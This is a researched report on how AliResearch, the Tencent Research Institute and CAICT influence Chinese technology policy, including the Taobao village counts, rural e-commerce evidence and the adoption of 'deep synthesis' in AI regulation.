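# AliResearch and other Chinese corporate think tanks in technology policy

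## What AliResearch is and how it compares with Tencent's, JD's, Baidu's and the state's research bodies

AliResearch (阿里研究院) is the policy research institute of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, which founded it in April 2007. Its staff study the digital economy and technology policy, write reports and journal articles, and work with universities and international organisations. Knoema's *Ali Research Institute*, which uses the institute's own promotional language, describes it as a "think tank platform" whose researchers work with online merchants, service providers, platforms and users. The merchants matter because their activity on Alibaba's sites produces data that outside scholars cannot easily get.

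Other Chinese technology companies also have research arms. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, has an in-house policy think tank called the Tencent Research Institute (腾讯研究院). The most prominent state institution is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Researchers at all of these organizations write about rules that the companies will later have to obey, and Chinese regulators often consult outside experts when they draft such rules. Companies therefore have a motive to fund policy research and some chance of getting it read, though it is much harder to establish whether the research changes anything.

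AliResearch has worked on rural development and AI. It counts "Taobao villages", villages that pass its thresholds for online sales and number of active shops. One of its directors helped write a proposed AI law.

### Who runs AliResearch, and where it sits in the company

Gao Hongbing, an earlier president of the institute, was also a vice president of Alibaba Group. According to *Gao Hongbing*, an undated speaker profile from the UN's industrial development agency (UNIDO), Gao had long experience drafting internet regulations and strategies for "informatization", the Chinese official term for spreading information technology through the economy and government. Gao had also sat on policy and strategy councils at Huawei, Tencent and Baidu. The profile does not mention a ministry post.

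It is unclear who leads the institute in 2026. The best recent evidence about its senior staff concerns Fu Hongyu, who in September 2025 directed both its AI Governance Center and its Data Economy Center, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Fu Hongyu* (2025). Fu was also head researcher of Alibaba's science and technology ethics committee, an adjunct associate professor at a university of electronic science, and a researcher at a Tsinghua University centre for industrial development and environmental governance. Fu also led major projects of the National Social Science Fund, a state research fund. A reader who sees Fu's work under the Tsinghua title could easily miss the Alibaba affiliation.

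Fu's publications, which give a fair idea of the AI Governance Center's work, include reports on generative AI and on AI security as a "global public good", and articles on transparency, AI impact assessment and "agile" governance of algorithms. Agile governance would likely appeal to a platform company, since it means regulation that officials expect to revise quickly as a technology changes, with industry practice helping to shape standards.

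It is not known whether AliResearch reports to Alibaba's public affairs department, which deals with government. Tongji University's *Liu Song*, an undated profile of another Alibaba vice president, puts Liu in charge of both public affairs and industry research in cloud computing, big data and AI. This suggests that AliResearch might report to public affairs too, but Liu's research brief may have been separate from the institute.

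The careers of three current or former AliResearch staff show recruitment from state research institutes and commercial policy analysis, but none includes a confirmed job in a ministry. Li Ying, a deputy director of its industrial research centre, earlier spent five years as a research director at a national centre for industrial information security, according to The Org's *李颖*, an entry in a third-party organisation chart. Meng Ye, formerly a senior expert at AliResearch, came from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, according to the World Economic Forum's *Meng Ye*. The World Economic Forum's *Aileen Wang* describes a deputy director for strategic research who interpreted Chinese fiscal and monetary policy for investors at Thomson Reuters before running AliResearch's dealings with international organisations.

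### Alibaba's other institutes

Alibaba keeps founding institutes, several of them with confusingly similar names, and it is easy to credit AliResearch with another unit's work.

DAMO Academy is the company's technical laboratory. When Alibaba announced it in October 2017, China Daily's *阿里巴巴成立“达摩院” 三年将投千亿* (2017) reported a plan to spend more than 100 billion yuan over three years, with seven new labs in China and abroad and early work on quantum computing and machine learning. The Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory, whose name is almost identical to that of Fu's centre, is also technical. Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory* (2021) reported that it launched in July 2021 with 120 researchers, who worked on adversarial learning, algorithmic fairness and other topics across more than 200 AI applications. In June 2026 Alibaba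 added an AI Future Research Institute for frontier AI technology under its chief scientist, Zhou Jingren, according to Taibo's *Alibaba's Big Model Organizational Structure Upgrade* (2026).

Luohan Academy is closer to AliResearch in subject, since it studies the social and economic effects of digital technology. Alibaba started it in Hangzhou in June 2018 as an open institute with an academic committee that included seven Nobel laureates in economics, according to the World Economic Forum's *Long Chen*. Ant Group, the financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, also has an active research institute. The institute's head, Li Zhenhua, spoke on AI governance at the World AI Conference in July 2026. According to Caixin's *蚂蚁集团研究院院长李振华：让AI模型对齐人类价值伦理* (2026), Li used AI health products as an example and described their technical, legal and ethical risks, from hallucinated advice to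 doctors losing skills by relying on the software.

Alibaba sometimes publishes on policy under the group's name alone. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (roughly, "Global AI governance and the Chinese approach"), a consultation draft produced with Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, credits Alibaba Group and not AliResearch. Its introduction presents China's framework for generative AI as a basic consensus among government, industry and academia, one that will keep changing as the models and their uses change. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Xue Lan, who leads the Tsinghua institute, as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. The joint paper therefore connects Alibaba to someone senior officials listen to, but it is no evidence that Xue passed any of Alibaba's position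 on to them.

### Tencent, JD, Baidu and the state bodies

The Tencent Research Institute is AliResearch's nearest equivalent. Tencent's term for AI-generated media, "deep synthesis", entered Chinese regulation, and on that evidence Tencent has had a clearer success than Alibaba. Little public information is available about the institute's budget, staff and reporting line.

The easiest research units to find at JD.com, another large e-commerce company, are technical laboratories. Bowen Zhou was founding dean of the JD AI Research Institute and worked at the company from 2017 to 2021, according to Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*. Tsinghua's *Visiting Professor* lists Dacheng Tao, a specialist in AI and data science, as first director of the JD Explore Academy. Yu Zheng, who works on big-data analysis and machine learning, was managing director of JD Intelligent Cities Research, according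 to Southwest Jiaotong University's *Current Leaders*. These profiles do not show which of the three laboratories still operate in 2026. There is too little evidence of a JD unit for policy or legal research to determine what it publishes or whether it is active.

The record for Baidu, the search and AI company, is thinner still, with no confirmed active policy research unit. The company itself does take part in technical bodies. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that do work similar to the British and American AI safety institutes, lists Baidu among seven members of a national standards group on large models, together with Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. JD and Baidu may make their case to officials mainly through engineers and government relations staff, without a public think tank, which would leave much less of a public record.

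CAICT advises the ministry, tests companies' products and convenes the companies, and no corporate institute has a comparable position. Its experts often publish articles that set out the ministry's view, and they contribute to policy and legislation, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. CAICT has tested AI systems as a third party since 2018. Companies have a commercial reason to submit to its tests, since they can show a good score to customers. It also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which had more than 500 members by a 2021 count, including companies, universities and agencies.

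| Body | Owner | Funding | Data | Typical output | Formal role in rule-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliResearch | Alibaba | In-house; budget unclear | Alibaba's platforms and merchants | Policy reports, journal articles, Taobao village counts | None known |
| Tencent Research Institute | Tencent | In-house; budget unclear | Unclear | Policy research | None known |
| JD units | JD.com | In-house; budgets unclear | Unclear | Technical research; policy output unclear | None known |
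| Baidu units | Baidu | Unclear | Unclear | Policy output unclear | None known for a research unit; the company joins standards work |
| CAICT | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | State body; breakdown unclear | Results of its own AI tests | Policy papers, AI evaluations | Advises on policy and legislation; cannot issue rules itself |

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) is a state institute that works on technical standards. The state-linked China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025. According to Singer and colleagues, it is a coalition of existing institutions, including CAICT, that represents China in international discussions of AI safety and advises the government.

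### How outside research gets into a rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, drafted most of its first AI rules. The most useful account of how it did so is *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Sheehan traces the finished regulations back to the people and ideas behind them and describes a process with four layers. Real-world events create a problem; the priorities of Xi Jinping and the Communist Party define what kind of problem it is; scholars, journalists and companies argue over solutions; and the bureaucracy turns some of the arguments into law. Corporate researchers work in the third layer, though proposals move back and forth between the layers.

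By the time a company institute publishes its advice, the party may already have decided that there will be a rule. In December 2020 the Central Committee issued the first party policy document to call for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China had been raising its own concerns with the committee, and wrote the draft rules after the committee approved those concerns. The approval left open what the rules would cover and how strict they would be.

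Companies can also reach policymakers through informal contact. When CAC officials first met AI companies to discuss the algorithms the companies had to register, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies' representatives fell back on metaphors and simple language. These meetings dealt with compliance, not drafting. Still, a regulator with little technical understanding needs somebody to explain the technology, and the companies are an obvious source.

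Regulators also commission work. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how they tried stopgap measures on particular applications between 2017 and 2020, while asking policy analysts and technical organisations close to the government to explore different ways to regulate. The state's own institutes have a large advantage for such work. CAICT's experts had worked closely with the CAC on AI governance projects, and Sheehan describes CAICT as particularly influential among the think tanks.

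The CAC then writes a draft, often with help from experts at other institutions, such as scholars from think tanks under the industry or science ministry. Corporate institutes are absent from that description. A company researcher might still reach the drafters through a university co-author or an industry body, which is one reason to note posts like Fu's at Tsinghua. Outsiders see little of how a draft then moves around inside the CAC, or of the bargaining with other ministries.

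Public comment comes next. The CAC alone issued the draft on recommendation algorithms, on 27 August 2021, but three other agencies, including the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, joined it in signing the final version on 31 December. The draft on deep synthesis appeared on 28 January 2022 and became final ten months later, with the same two ministries as co-signatories. Co-signing gives other ministries a stake in the rule and helps with enforcement. It may also give their think tanks another chance to advise on it. CAICT's parent ministry signed both regulations, so CAICT could in principle advise both its own ministry and, directly, the CAC.

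### Access, adoption and causal influence

Claims that a think tank "shaped" a policy usually run together three things that need quite different evidence.

Access means that officials consulted an institute or gave it a seat. Membership lists, commissions and records of meetings are enough to show it. For example, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes a working group on AI safety evaluation under an industry association that the CAC manages. Its members include Tencent, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and Baidu, alongside universities and state bodies. This is good evidence that the companies had access, but it doesn't show that AliResearch or the Tencent Research Institute took part.

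Adoption means that an institute's words or ideas later appear in policy. Showing it requires a dated publication, a later official text, and a match specific enough that coincidence is unlikely. A rare technical term or an unusual clause is much better evidence than a phrase like "agile governance", which an expert committee connected to the science ministry included among eight principles for AI in June 2019. A recent AliResearch paper in favour of agile governance and a later rule that applies it could both have drawn on those principles.

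Causal influence means that the institute changed what policy would otherwise have been. Showing it would require an early draft without the provision, a later draft with it, and a record from the period between them, ideally from officials who had been inclined toward a different policy, that the drafters took the provision from the institute. Such evidence is rare in any country, and Chinese ministries do not make it easy to find.

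An institute that publishes a proposal a year before a rule may have persuaded the regulator, or it may have correctly guessed what the regulator would do. State and party newspapers often flag a problem before regulators act on it, and companies read those papers closely.

In one of the better-documented cases of outside research changing a Chinese AI rule, the research came from sociologists rather than a corporate think tank, and the change went against the platforms. The sociologists had studied how delivery apps set routes and deadlines for riders. In 2020 a magazine article that drew on their work went viral and caused a public outcry. Within a year, regulators had added worker protections to the rules on recommendation algorithms, which had started out as a measure to control online content. Sheehan can trace the idea from the research through the article and the outcry to the clause.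 Worker protections are also an odd fit for a regulation about content, so the clause is hard to explain without the outcry.

By comparison, the CAC's April 2023 draft rule on generative AI required training data and generated content to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot developer could promise. Scholars, companies and officials debated the draft in workshops, in academic papers and through lobbying, and the final version was significantly less restrictive. The companies got much of what they wanted, but many scholars and officials were also worried about crushing a young industry, and the government wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Nobody can tell from the two texts alone whose argument persuaded the CAC, or whether it would have softened the draft anyway.

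## AliResearch and rural e-commerce: Taobao villages and funded university research

Li, Zhang and Wang's *我国淘宝村发展特征及其应对策略研究综述*, a review of Chinese research on Taobao villages, traces the term to 2009, when the press reported on Dongfeng, a village in Jiangsu province. More than 1,000 households there began making furniture and selling it on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. AliResearch defined the term and began counting the villages that met the definition. State media and World Bank reports later cited the count, and Alibaba used it to support the broader claim that e-commerce can lift rural areas out of poverty.

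### What the count measures

A footnote in AliResearch's *中国淘宝村研究报告（2016）*, its report on the villages it had found by August 2016, gives the exact definition of a Taobao village. The sellers must work in a rural area, and the unit is the administrative village, meaning one with its own village committee. Yearly online sales must reach 10 million yuan, and the village must also have either at least 100 active shops or active shops equal to at least 10% of its households. Yicai Global's *Taobao Villages in Rural China Top USD146.5 Billion in Sales*, a story on the 2020 count of 5,425 villages, joined the sales and shop requirements with "or", which would be a much looser standard.

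AliResearch found 3 Taobao villages in 2009, 20 in 2013 and 4,310 by June 2019, according to Xinhua's *China's "Taobao Villages" top 4,000* (2019). The latest confirmed count, reported in China Daily's *Yiwu home to most e-commerce villages in China* (2022), is 7,780 in 2022, up 11% in a year.

Some of this growth comes from the sales threshold, which was 10 million yuan in 2016 and had not risen by 2022. Chinese online retail sales rose from 1.9 trillion yuan in 2013 to 5.2 trillion in 2016, according to *Inclusive Growth and E-commerce*, a 2017 report by AliResearch. A village that kept the same share of the market over those three years would have seen its sales almost triple. To work out how many villages crossed the threshold this way, a researcher would need sales figures for the villages below it, which Alibaba holds.

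The label is also weak evidence that anyone in the village earns a good living, because its thresholds measure turnover rather than income. A village of 500 households qualifies with 50 shops and 10 million yuan of yearly sales, or 200,000 yuan per shop. If the shops keep 5% of sales as profit (an assumed figure), each makes 10,000 yuan a year, which is 1,000 yuan per household when spread over the whole village. Wages for packing or sewing would add to that income, and a higher margin would raise it, but the thresholds measure neither wages nor margins. Many villages were also close to the minimum. According to *An introduction to Taobao Villages* on Alizila, Alibaba's corporate news site, 60% of the villages on the 2015 list sold between 10 and 30 million yuan.

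Sellers in Taobao villages are not always locals. AliResearch's 2016 report names five villages in Guangzhou and Yiwu with some of the highest shop counts in the country, and in all five most of the sellers came from elsewhere. Six coastal provinces had 97% of that year's Taobao villages. These places had factories, roads and buyers nearby, and some would probably have done well without the internet.

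### From the count to government programmes

In January 2014 the central authorities made rural e-commerce a goal in the No. 1 Central Document, their annual statement of rural policy. *Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce* (Couture, Faber and colleagues, 2018) says that case studies of successful "e-commerce villages" motivated policies of this kind, and gives the Taobao villages as a prominent example. But it makes the point in passing and does not trace any clause of the document to AliResearch, which had found only 20 Taobao villages by the end of 2013. Officials could instead have read about Dongfeng in a newspaper or noticed how fast online shopping was growing.

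Later central policy is also hard to attribute to the institute. The state's Rural E-Commerce Demonstration Program had supported 1,016 counties by 2018, according to *E-commerce Development*, a joint report by the World Bank and Alibaba Group (2019). Provinces chose the counties based on their logistics, internet access and local industries, and the report does not list Taobao villages among the criteria. By then the government was also turning toward a broader "digital village" strategy. Ni, Noda and colleagues (2023), in *The Planning and Design of Chinese "Digital Villages"*, link this shift partly to problems that rural e-commerce had brought, and to a wish to regulate the market as well as promote it. The central plan for 2022 to 2025, *数字乡村发展行动计划（2022-2025年）*, makes the rural digital economy a priority, but its statement of guiding principles does not mention Taobao villages.

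There is better evidence for local government, at least of access to it. Pingxiang, an officially designated poor county in Hebei, had 10 Taobao villages in 2016 and budgeted 3 million yuan a year to support e-commerce. Cao county in Shandong had 48, put the same amount into e-commerce for poor households, and took advice from AliResearch and several universities. These details come from AliResearch's own report, and AliResearch has an obvious interest in success stories. Alibaba later assigned long-serving employees to some counties as "rural revitalization commissioners". Slides by Alibaba (2022) describe 26 of them, whose work included suggestions for counties' five-year plans. The company therefore took part in local planning, though the slides credit the commissioners and not AliResearch.

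The institute also promoted the villages directly abroad. Gao Hongbing, then its director, spoke in April 2017 at a Geneva conference of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. *Inclusive Growth and E-commerce* (Gao, 2017), the slides for the talk, describes the Taobao village as a "role model of rural development" and contrasts it with an older approach based on handing out money. It also recommends that governments support small firms through taxes and finance, and write new rules for digital trade together with companies. AliResearch wrote a report of the same name, with forewords by a deputy director-general of the World Trade Organization and by Pakistan's ambassador to it. UNCTAD's website carries both the slides and the report, so a reader could easily mistake the report for UN research.

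Thailand is a clearer case of adoption. It designed a "Smart Village" programme after field visits to Taobao villages, according to a press report that Couture and colleagues cite. It is unclear whether AliResearch's publications influenced the programme, since the visitors could see the villages for themselves.

### The World Bank study

In October 2016 the World Bank and Alibaba signed an agreement to study rural e-commerce together. AliResearch's 2016 report quotes a speech that the Bank's China director, Bert Hofman, gave at a Taobao village summit around the same time. In it, he called the villages an economic miracle and said the Bank would try to copy China's success elsewhere. He had in effect announced the lesson more than a year before the Bank's partners surveyed any households.

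Three of the 2019 report's six authors came from Alibaba. One was from AliResearch, and the company's director for rural and government affairs led the Alibaba team. Peking University surveyed 1,400 households for the report, according to the World Bank's *In China's Taobao villages, e-commerce is one way to bring new jobs*. The sample represented the 2,118 villages on AliResearch's 2017 list. The team added Alibaba's sales data by county and two indexes that AliResearch had built from the company's transactions.

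The best-known result is that households selling online had 80% more income per head than other households in the same villages. But Luo and Niu found in a background paper that sellers were also more likely to have a younger head of household, a secondary education and experience of working in a city. People like that tend to earn more whatever they do. The survey also left out villages not on AliResearch's list, so it can't show how a Taobao village would have fared without Taobao.

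The joint report openly states that it does not "investigate or assert a causal relationship" between e-commerce and household welfare. But a few pages later it mentions "some indications" that selling online has a strong positive effect on income, which is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer.

The report also includes many findings that are unflattering to the company. Few shops survived their first years. Owners named the cost of online advertising as one of their three main obstacles, and much of that money presumably went to the platform. The figures on poor counties are awkward for a poverty programme. Only 45 of the 3,202 Taobao villages in 2018 (1.4%) were in officially poor counties, and the top quarter of poor counties had 90% of those counties' online sales.

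The publicity left out most of this. *E-commerce creates jobs and reduces inequality in developing countries* (2019), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presented an association as a cause in its headline. Alizila's *Taobao Villages Driving 'Inclusive Growth' in Rural China* reported that incomes in Taobao villages were almost three times the average for rural households. It attributed the gap to e-commerce, although the villages are mostly on the rich coast and the rural average includes the poorest inland provinces.

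The World Bank study is still much stronger evidence of adoption than anything in central Chinese policy. The Bank adopted AliResearch's category, thresholds and list of villages, and published the result as a lesson for other countries. It is unclear whether the Bank changed its lending or advice afterwards.

### Topics for university researchers

Alibaba also offered scholars research topics through its Living Water programme (活水计划). Alibaba's *2020阿里活水计划开放研究项目* (2020) lists 57 topics, and the largest group, with 17, covers rural e-commerce and digital villages.

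Some entries assume the answers to their own research questions. One, on how rural e-commerce affects county economies and poverty, begins by calling Taobao villages a "new engine" of rural revival. Another, on selling farm produce through Taobao's livestreams, says the service already helps poor areas, then calls for research on its value in fighting poverty. A third aims to make research on Taobao villages international, possibly as a series of reports from UN bodies, before there are any findings to publish.

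That description doesn't fit the whole list. One topic is an empirical comparison of Taobao villages with other villages, which the World Bank study lacked. Another is whether the many acquisitions by big internet companies help or harm the industry. A third is an evaluation of Alibaba's own poverty fund, although its description opens by praising how much the fund has done. The topics on competition law also tend to favor the company. One includes a warning that regulators who apply traditional ideas to internet platforms often get things wrong.

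The list has no terms on funding, access to data or the right to publish. Those terms matter more than the wording of the topics, because a scholar with a grant, full data and a guarantee of publication could answer "no" to a loaded question, while one whose access depends on the company's goodwill might avoid doing so even with a neutral question. Without the terms, it is unclear how independent the resulting research was or how much of it Alibaba paid for.

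AliResearch's 2016 report had eight authors, five of whom worked or studied at universities while also holding positions at Alibaba's research centre for rural areas. One of the five, Luo Zhendong of Nanjing University, co-wrote *集聚与裂变* (Shan and Luo), a study of where Taobao villages form. The study uses AliResearch's criteria, discloses Luo's guest post at the Alibaba centre and names a state science foundation as its funder. A company can therefore influence a field without funding it, by supplying the definition and the list of cases. In their review, Li and colleagues criticise research on Taobao villages for keeping to a narrow set of places and methods, and recommend more work on poorer areas and social problems.

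### The randomised trial

The best evidence on whether e-commerce raises rural incomes comes from the trial by Couture and colleagues. They studied a programme that the government and a large e-commerce firm launched after the 2014 policy document. The paper does not name the firm, but the World Bank and Alibaba report identifies the programme as Alibaba's Rural Taobao. The firm built warehouses near county towns and put a terminal in each village, with a paid manager to help people buy and sell. A subsidy covered delivery between the county town and the village. The warehouses and subsidy could be used only for shipments on the firm's platform, so public support for rural trade also helped the firm expand.

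The economists worked in eight counties in Anhui, Henan and Guizhou. They asked the firm for its list of planned villages in each county, plus five additional suitable villages, which gave 432 candidates. They randomly chose 60 of these to receive the programme and 40 to go without it. They surveyed 28 households per village at the start, then returned a year later and added 10 more households per village.

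The programme reached only 38 of the 60 villages assigned to receive it, and it also reached 5 of the 40 control villages, a difference of about 51 percentage points. The economists therefore compared the groups as assigned, then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect where the programme arrived. Monthly income per head was 7.9 yuan lower in the direct comparison and 14.5 yuan lower in the scaled-up estimate, against an average of 915.5 yuan in the control villages.

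These estimates are effectively zero, but imprecise. The second has a standard error of 129.9 yuan, so its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 270 yuan to a gain of about 240. A gain of a quarter of income would still fall within that range. An index of 14 income-related measures gives a more precise result, consistent with at most a very small improvement in the villages assigned to the programme.

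The firm's own records are stronger evidence against a large gain. They cover about 12,000 villages in five provinces. More than two years after the programme arrived, the average village was sending out around 10 parcels a month, weighing 30 kilograms in total. Couture and colleagues valued these goods at the average price per kilogram of Chinese exports and counted the full value as local income. Even on those generous assumptions, income rose by at most 0.17%. The records miss anything villagers shipped through other networks, though most villages in the trial had no commercial parcel service before the programme.

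The gains went to shoppers. In villages that previously had no parcel delivery, the cost of retail goods fell by 0.8% for the average household and by 5.6% for the roughly 15% of households that used the service. These users tended to be younger and richer, and to live in more remote places. The version published in an economics journal (Couture, Faber and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern.

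The trial cannot show that furniture sellers in Dongfeng gained nothing. Dongfeng's trade grew because local people spotted a product and copied one another, whereas the trial put terminals in randomly chosen villages. One year is also a short time to build an industry.

The policy argument still fails despite this reply. The firm had picked candidates for the trial that had enough people, passable roads and a capable shop manager, so the trial villages should have done better than most. The records for the 12,000 villages would also have shown a rare runaway success, as long as it shipped through the firm. At the same export price, all the goods those villages sent out in 16 months were worth about 78 million yuan, or 58 million a year. Six villages that barely met AliResearch's threshold would sell more than that in a year. Some of the 12,000 had joined only recently, but this is still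 a tiny amount of trade. Gao's slides had presented the Taobao villages alongside a plan to put service stations in 100,000 villages, and the trial is direct evidence against expecting those stations to produce more Taobao villages.

### Who controls the data

AliResearch defines Taobao villages and counts them, and Alibaba holds the sales data that an outsider would need to check the count. The World Bank's *Commerce in the Countryside* describes its list of Taobao villages as "provided by Alibaba". This control means Alibaba can steer research without altering any figures, by choosing which questions get data.

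Alibaba's defenders can reply that nobody else has the data. The company had 58% of China's online retail sales in 2018, against 16% for JD.com, its nearest rival. Researchers can use household surveys to measure income without Alibaba's help, but they cannot use them to track every parcel from 12,000 villages. If they had refused to work with Alibaba, they would have learned less, including about the company's failures.

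The trial is the best argument for that defence. Couture and colleagues thank Gao and another AliResearch researcher, Sheng Zhenzhong, for access to the transaction database, yet they report almost no benefit to rural producers. Luohan Academy, which Alibaba founded, published a summary of the trial on its website, *E-Commerce Connects the Countryside in China* (2020). But the economists had protections that many researchers lack. Their listed funders, among them the Gates Foundation, do not include Alibaba. They registered the design in advance and collected their own household data, so the company could not have hidden the income result by withholding its records. Sheng also co-wrote the World Bank report, which had no comparison villages and, on its Alibaba side, neither outside funding nor a design registered in advance. Nobody outside the company knows how many other researchers were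 refused access to the database.

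## Tencent, CAICT and the rules on AI-generated media

Tencent's research institute contributed the term "deep synthesis" (深度合成) to the rules on AI-generated media. The term covers the use of AI to generate or edit text, images, sound or video, and the CAC put it in the title of a regulation in 2022. Tencent had no equivalent to the data that only Alibaba could supply in the rural case. Most of the evidence on how the term came to be adopted comes from Sheehan.

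### The alarm over face-swapping

Tencent wanted to replace the word "deepfake", a blend of "deep learning" and "fake". It entered English in late 2017 from the username of a Reddit user who had put the faces of female celebrities onto performers in pornographic films. The Chinese controversy began in February 2019, when a user called "Face Change Bro" swapped one actress's face for another's in a scene from a 1994 television drama. The clip went viral, people argued about copyright and actors' incomes, and within two days the user had removed it and apologised.

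Legislators were revising the civil code at the time and responded within two months. In April, a subcommittee proposed banning the use of "information technology fabrication" to violate people's rights over their own likeness. It said "some ministries" had asked it to deal with face-swapping.

In August the face-swapping app Zao became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and a second outcry followed, this time about privacy and misinformation. In November the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued a rule on online audio and video that banned using deep learning to create or spread fake news and required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information". Sheehan thinks the rule was probably a rushed response to Zao, and finds it vague about which applications it covered. According to TechNode's *China targets deepfake content with new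 regulation* (2019), platforms had to mark audio and video made with deepfakes, deep learning, virtual reality or other new technologies. The CAC was therefore already writing broad rules six months before Tencent's report appeared.

### CAICT's committee

The CAC also needed to learn how the technology worked. In early 2019 it told the AIIA, the industry alliance that CAICT leads in practice, to set up a "Cyberspace Technical Committee" (网信技术委员会). CAICT ran the committee with Zhejiang University and an information institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its three topics were recommendation algorithms, the use of AI to detect illegal content, and deepfakes, which were probably included because of the viral clip.

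A slide deck on the AIIA's website outlines the first year's work. From January 2020 the committee asked companies to describe any software they had for making or detecting deepfakes, and invited recommendations. It started drafting methods for testing detection software and built a prototype "system for fabricated video management", about which little else is public. It also held seminars and workshops that brought together academics, think tanks and the leading platform companies.

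Its work on recommendation algorithms got further. The committee wrote a pledge in which companies promised to protect user data and "spread a positive and healthy online culture", as well as technical requirements for news recommendation systems. By 2020, companies could apply for a certificate based on those requirements. The certificate shows where regulation is heading, though it doesn't give a company full legal protection.

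Companies could therefore submit their views to the CAC several months before Tencent published its own. It is unclear whether Tencent did so.

### Tencent's report

The Tencent Research Institute published its report in May 2020, describing 2020 in the title as the first year of deep synthesis's commercialisation. The institute argued that "deepfake" was an "amateur and unscientific" name for all AI-generated content and unfairly stigmatised the technology. It proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement and described possible uses in entertainment, education and health care.

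The report acknowledged the risks of fraud, misinformation and election interference, and devoted a substantial section to American and European bills, China's existing rules and detection methods. But the institute concluded that the technology would neither undermine truth in society nor endanger the world order. It warned governments against rushing to regulate and asked them to be tolerant and prudent so that they would not block useful applications.

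The argument about terminology was sound. Sharpening an old photograph with software isn't fakery, and in 2020 Chinese policy writers were using "deepfake" for a much wider set of tools than face-swapping. The reassuring prediction about truth has held up badly. In January 2026 CAICT wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, its report on AI safety governance, that AI misinformation had grown from individual fraud into something that could systematically disrupt public understanding online. CAICT cited the news app Toutiao, which said it had blocked more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI content in 2024.

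Tencent had commercial reasons to want a gentler word than "deepfake". Besides WeChat, it owns streaming platforms, a film studio and some of the world's most successful online games, all of which could use AI-generated media. A strict deepfake law might have stopped that business before it started.

The company continued its campaign that summer when Jason Si, the institute's dean and a Tencent Group vice president, presented its white paper on AI at the World AI Conference on 10 July. In the paper, Tencent defended deepfake technology as "highly creative and groundbreaking" and urged regulators to "be prudent", according to MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good*. *Deepfakes for Good* notes that Tencent released the paper with new machine-learning platforms for entertainment and broadcasting.

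Three days after Si's speech, the institute published an article titled *"AI深度合成"首次纳入民法典* ("'AI deep synthesis' enters the Civil Code for the first time", 2020). The title presumably refers to the clause on likeness rights. That clause bans fabrication, so the institute was already applying its neutral term, "deep synthesis", to a law that legislators had written about fakes.

### From the report to the regulation

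In December 2020, seven months after Tencent's term "deep synthesis" became public, the Central Committee still used "deepfakes" in its call for rules. The CAC's draft of January 2022 used "deep synthesis" throughout. "Deepfake" appeared only in an accompanying article, which explained that the draft was a response to the Central Committee's call. The final version kept the new term. According to the official text, the CAC and its two co-signing ministries issued it on 25 November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023.

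Sheehan found that "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before Tencent's report. The term came into some use in policy circles over the next eighteen months, and then the CAC used it to name a regulation. This is good evidence that the CAC adopted Tencent's term, because the term was rare, the report is dated, and the wording matches exactly. But state media are a limited sample. An engineer or official could have used the phrase earlier in an unpublished document, and CAICT's committee was collecting that sort of material from companies in early 2020. Tencent's report is still by far the most likely source.

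Nobody outside the process knows how the term got into the draft. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's government relations staff may have lobbied for it, or that it may have spread until the drafters picked it up. Either way, Tencent probably changed the name of the regulation, since the Central Committee's instructions to the drafters used the word "deepfakes".

It is much harder to find Tencent's influence in the obligations. The ban on fake news and the conspicuous labels were already in the 2019 rule. The 2022 regulation added several burdens:

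- Providers must put an identifying digital watermark in everything their systems generate or edit.
- They must review users' prompts and the resulting output.
- Where a tool edits someone's biometric features, such as a face, they must remind the user to get that person's consent.
- Tools that edit such features, or whose output might involve national security or "the nation's image", need a security assessment.

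Tencent had asked for more tolerance than this. The regulation's first article lists its aims as promoting socialist core values, protecting national security and the public interest, and protecting the rights of citizens and organisations. It does not include the commercial promise of the technology, which took up much of Tencent's report. The long wait before the draft was not due to Tencent either, since the pandemic had slowed work on these rules in the first half of 2020 and the CAC then dealt with recommendation algorithms first.

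### Did the wider term backfire?

Tencent may have made the regulation broader. Chinese regulators had worried mainly about face-swapping. To show how useful the technology could be, Tencent's researchers described many kinds of AI-generated media not normally called deepfakes, and the CAC then adopted a definition that includes generated text and image enhancement. Sheehan suggests the report may have contributed to this, but acknowledges that the regulators may have planned a broad rule all along.

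The 2019 rule supports the second explanation, at least for sound and video, because the CAC had already regulated much more than face-swapping. Text is harder to explain this way because the rule covered only audiovisual services.

Because the regulation included text, it already covered chatbots on paper when OpenAI released ChatGPT, five days after the three agencies signed it. Providers whose systems could sway public opinion had to file details with the CAC's algorithm registry. In 2023 officials began accepting filings only once they were satisfied that a model was safe, which made registration work much like a licence. The generative AI rule of July 2023 required providers to meet their existing duties under the earlier regulations and did not create a new filing system.

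Still, the 2022 regulation's broad definition probably did Tencent little harm. The CAC produced a rule for generative AI within eight months of ChatGPT's release, and that rule would surely have covered chatbots even if the 2022 regulation had been only about face-swapping. A narrower definition might have spared Tencent a few months of obligations.

Tencent was also able to sell the technology. In April 2023, three months after the regulation took effect, it launched a service that made a digital clone of a person from short video and voice samples for $145, according to *Tencent Launches Deepfake Digital Clone Service in China* (2023), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The entry describes the product as "Deepfakes-as-a-Service" rather than using Tencent's preferred vocabulary.

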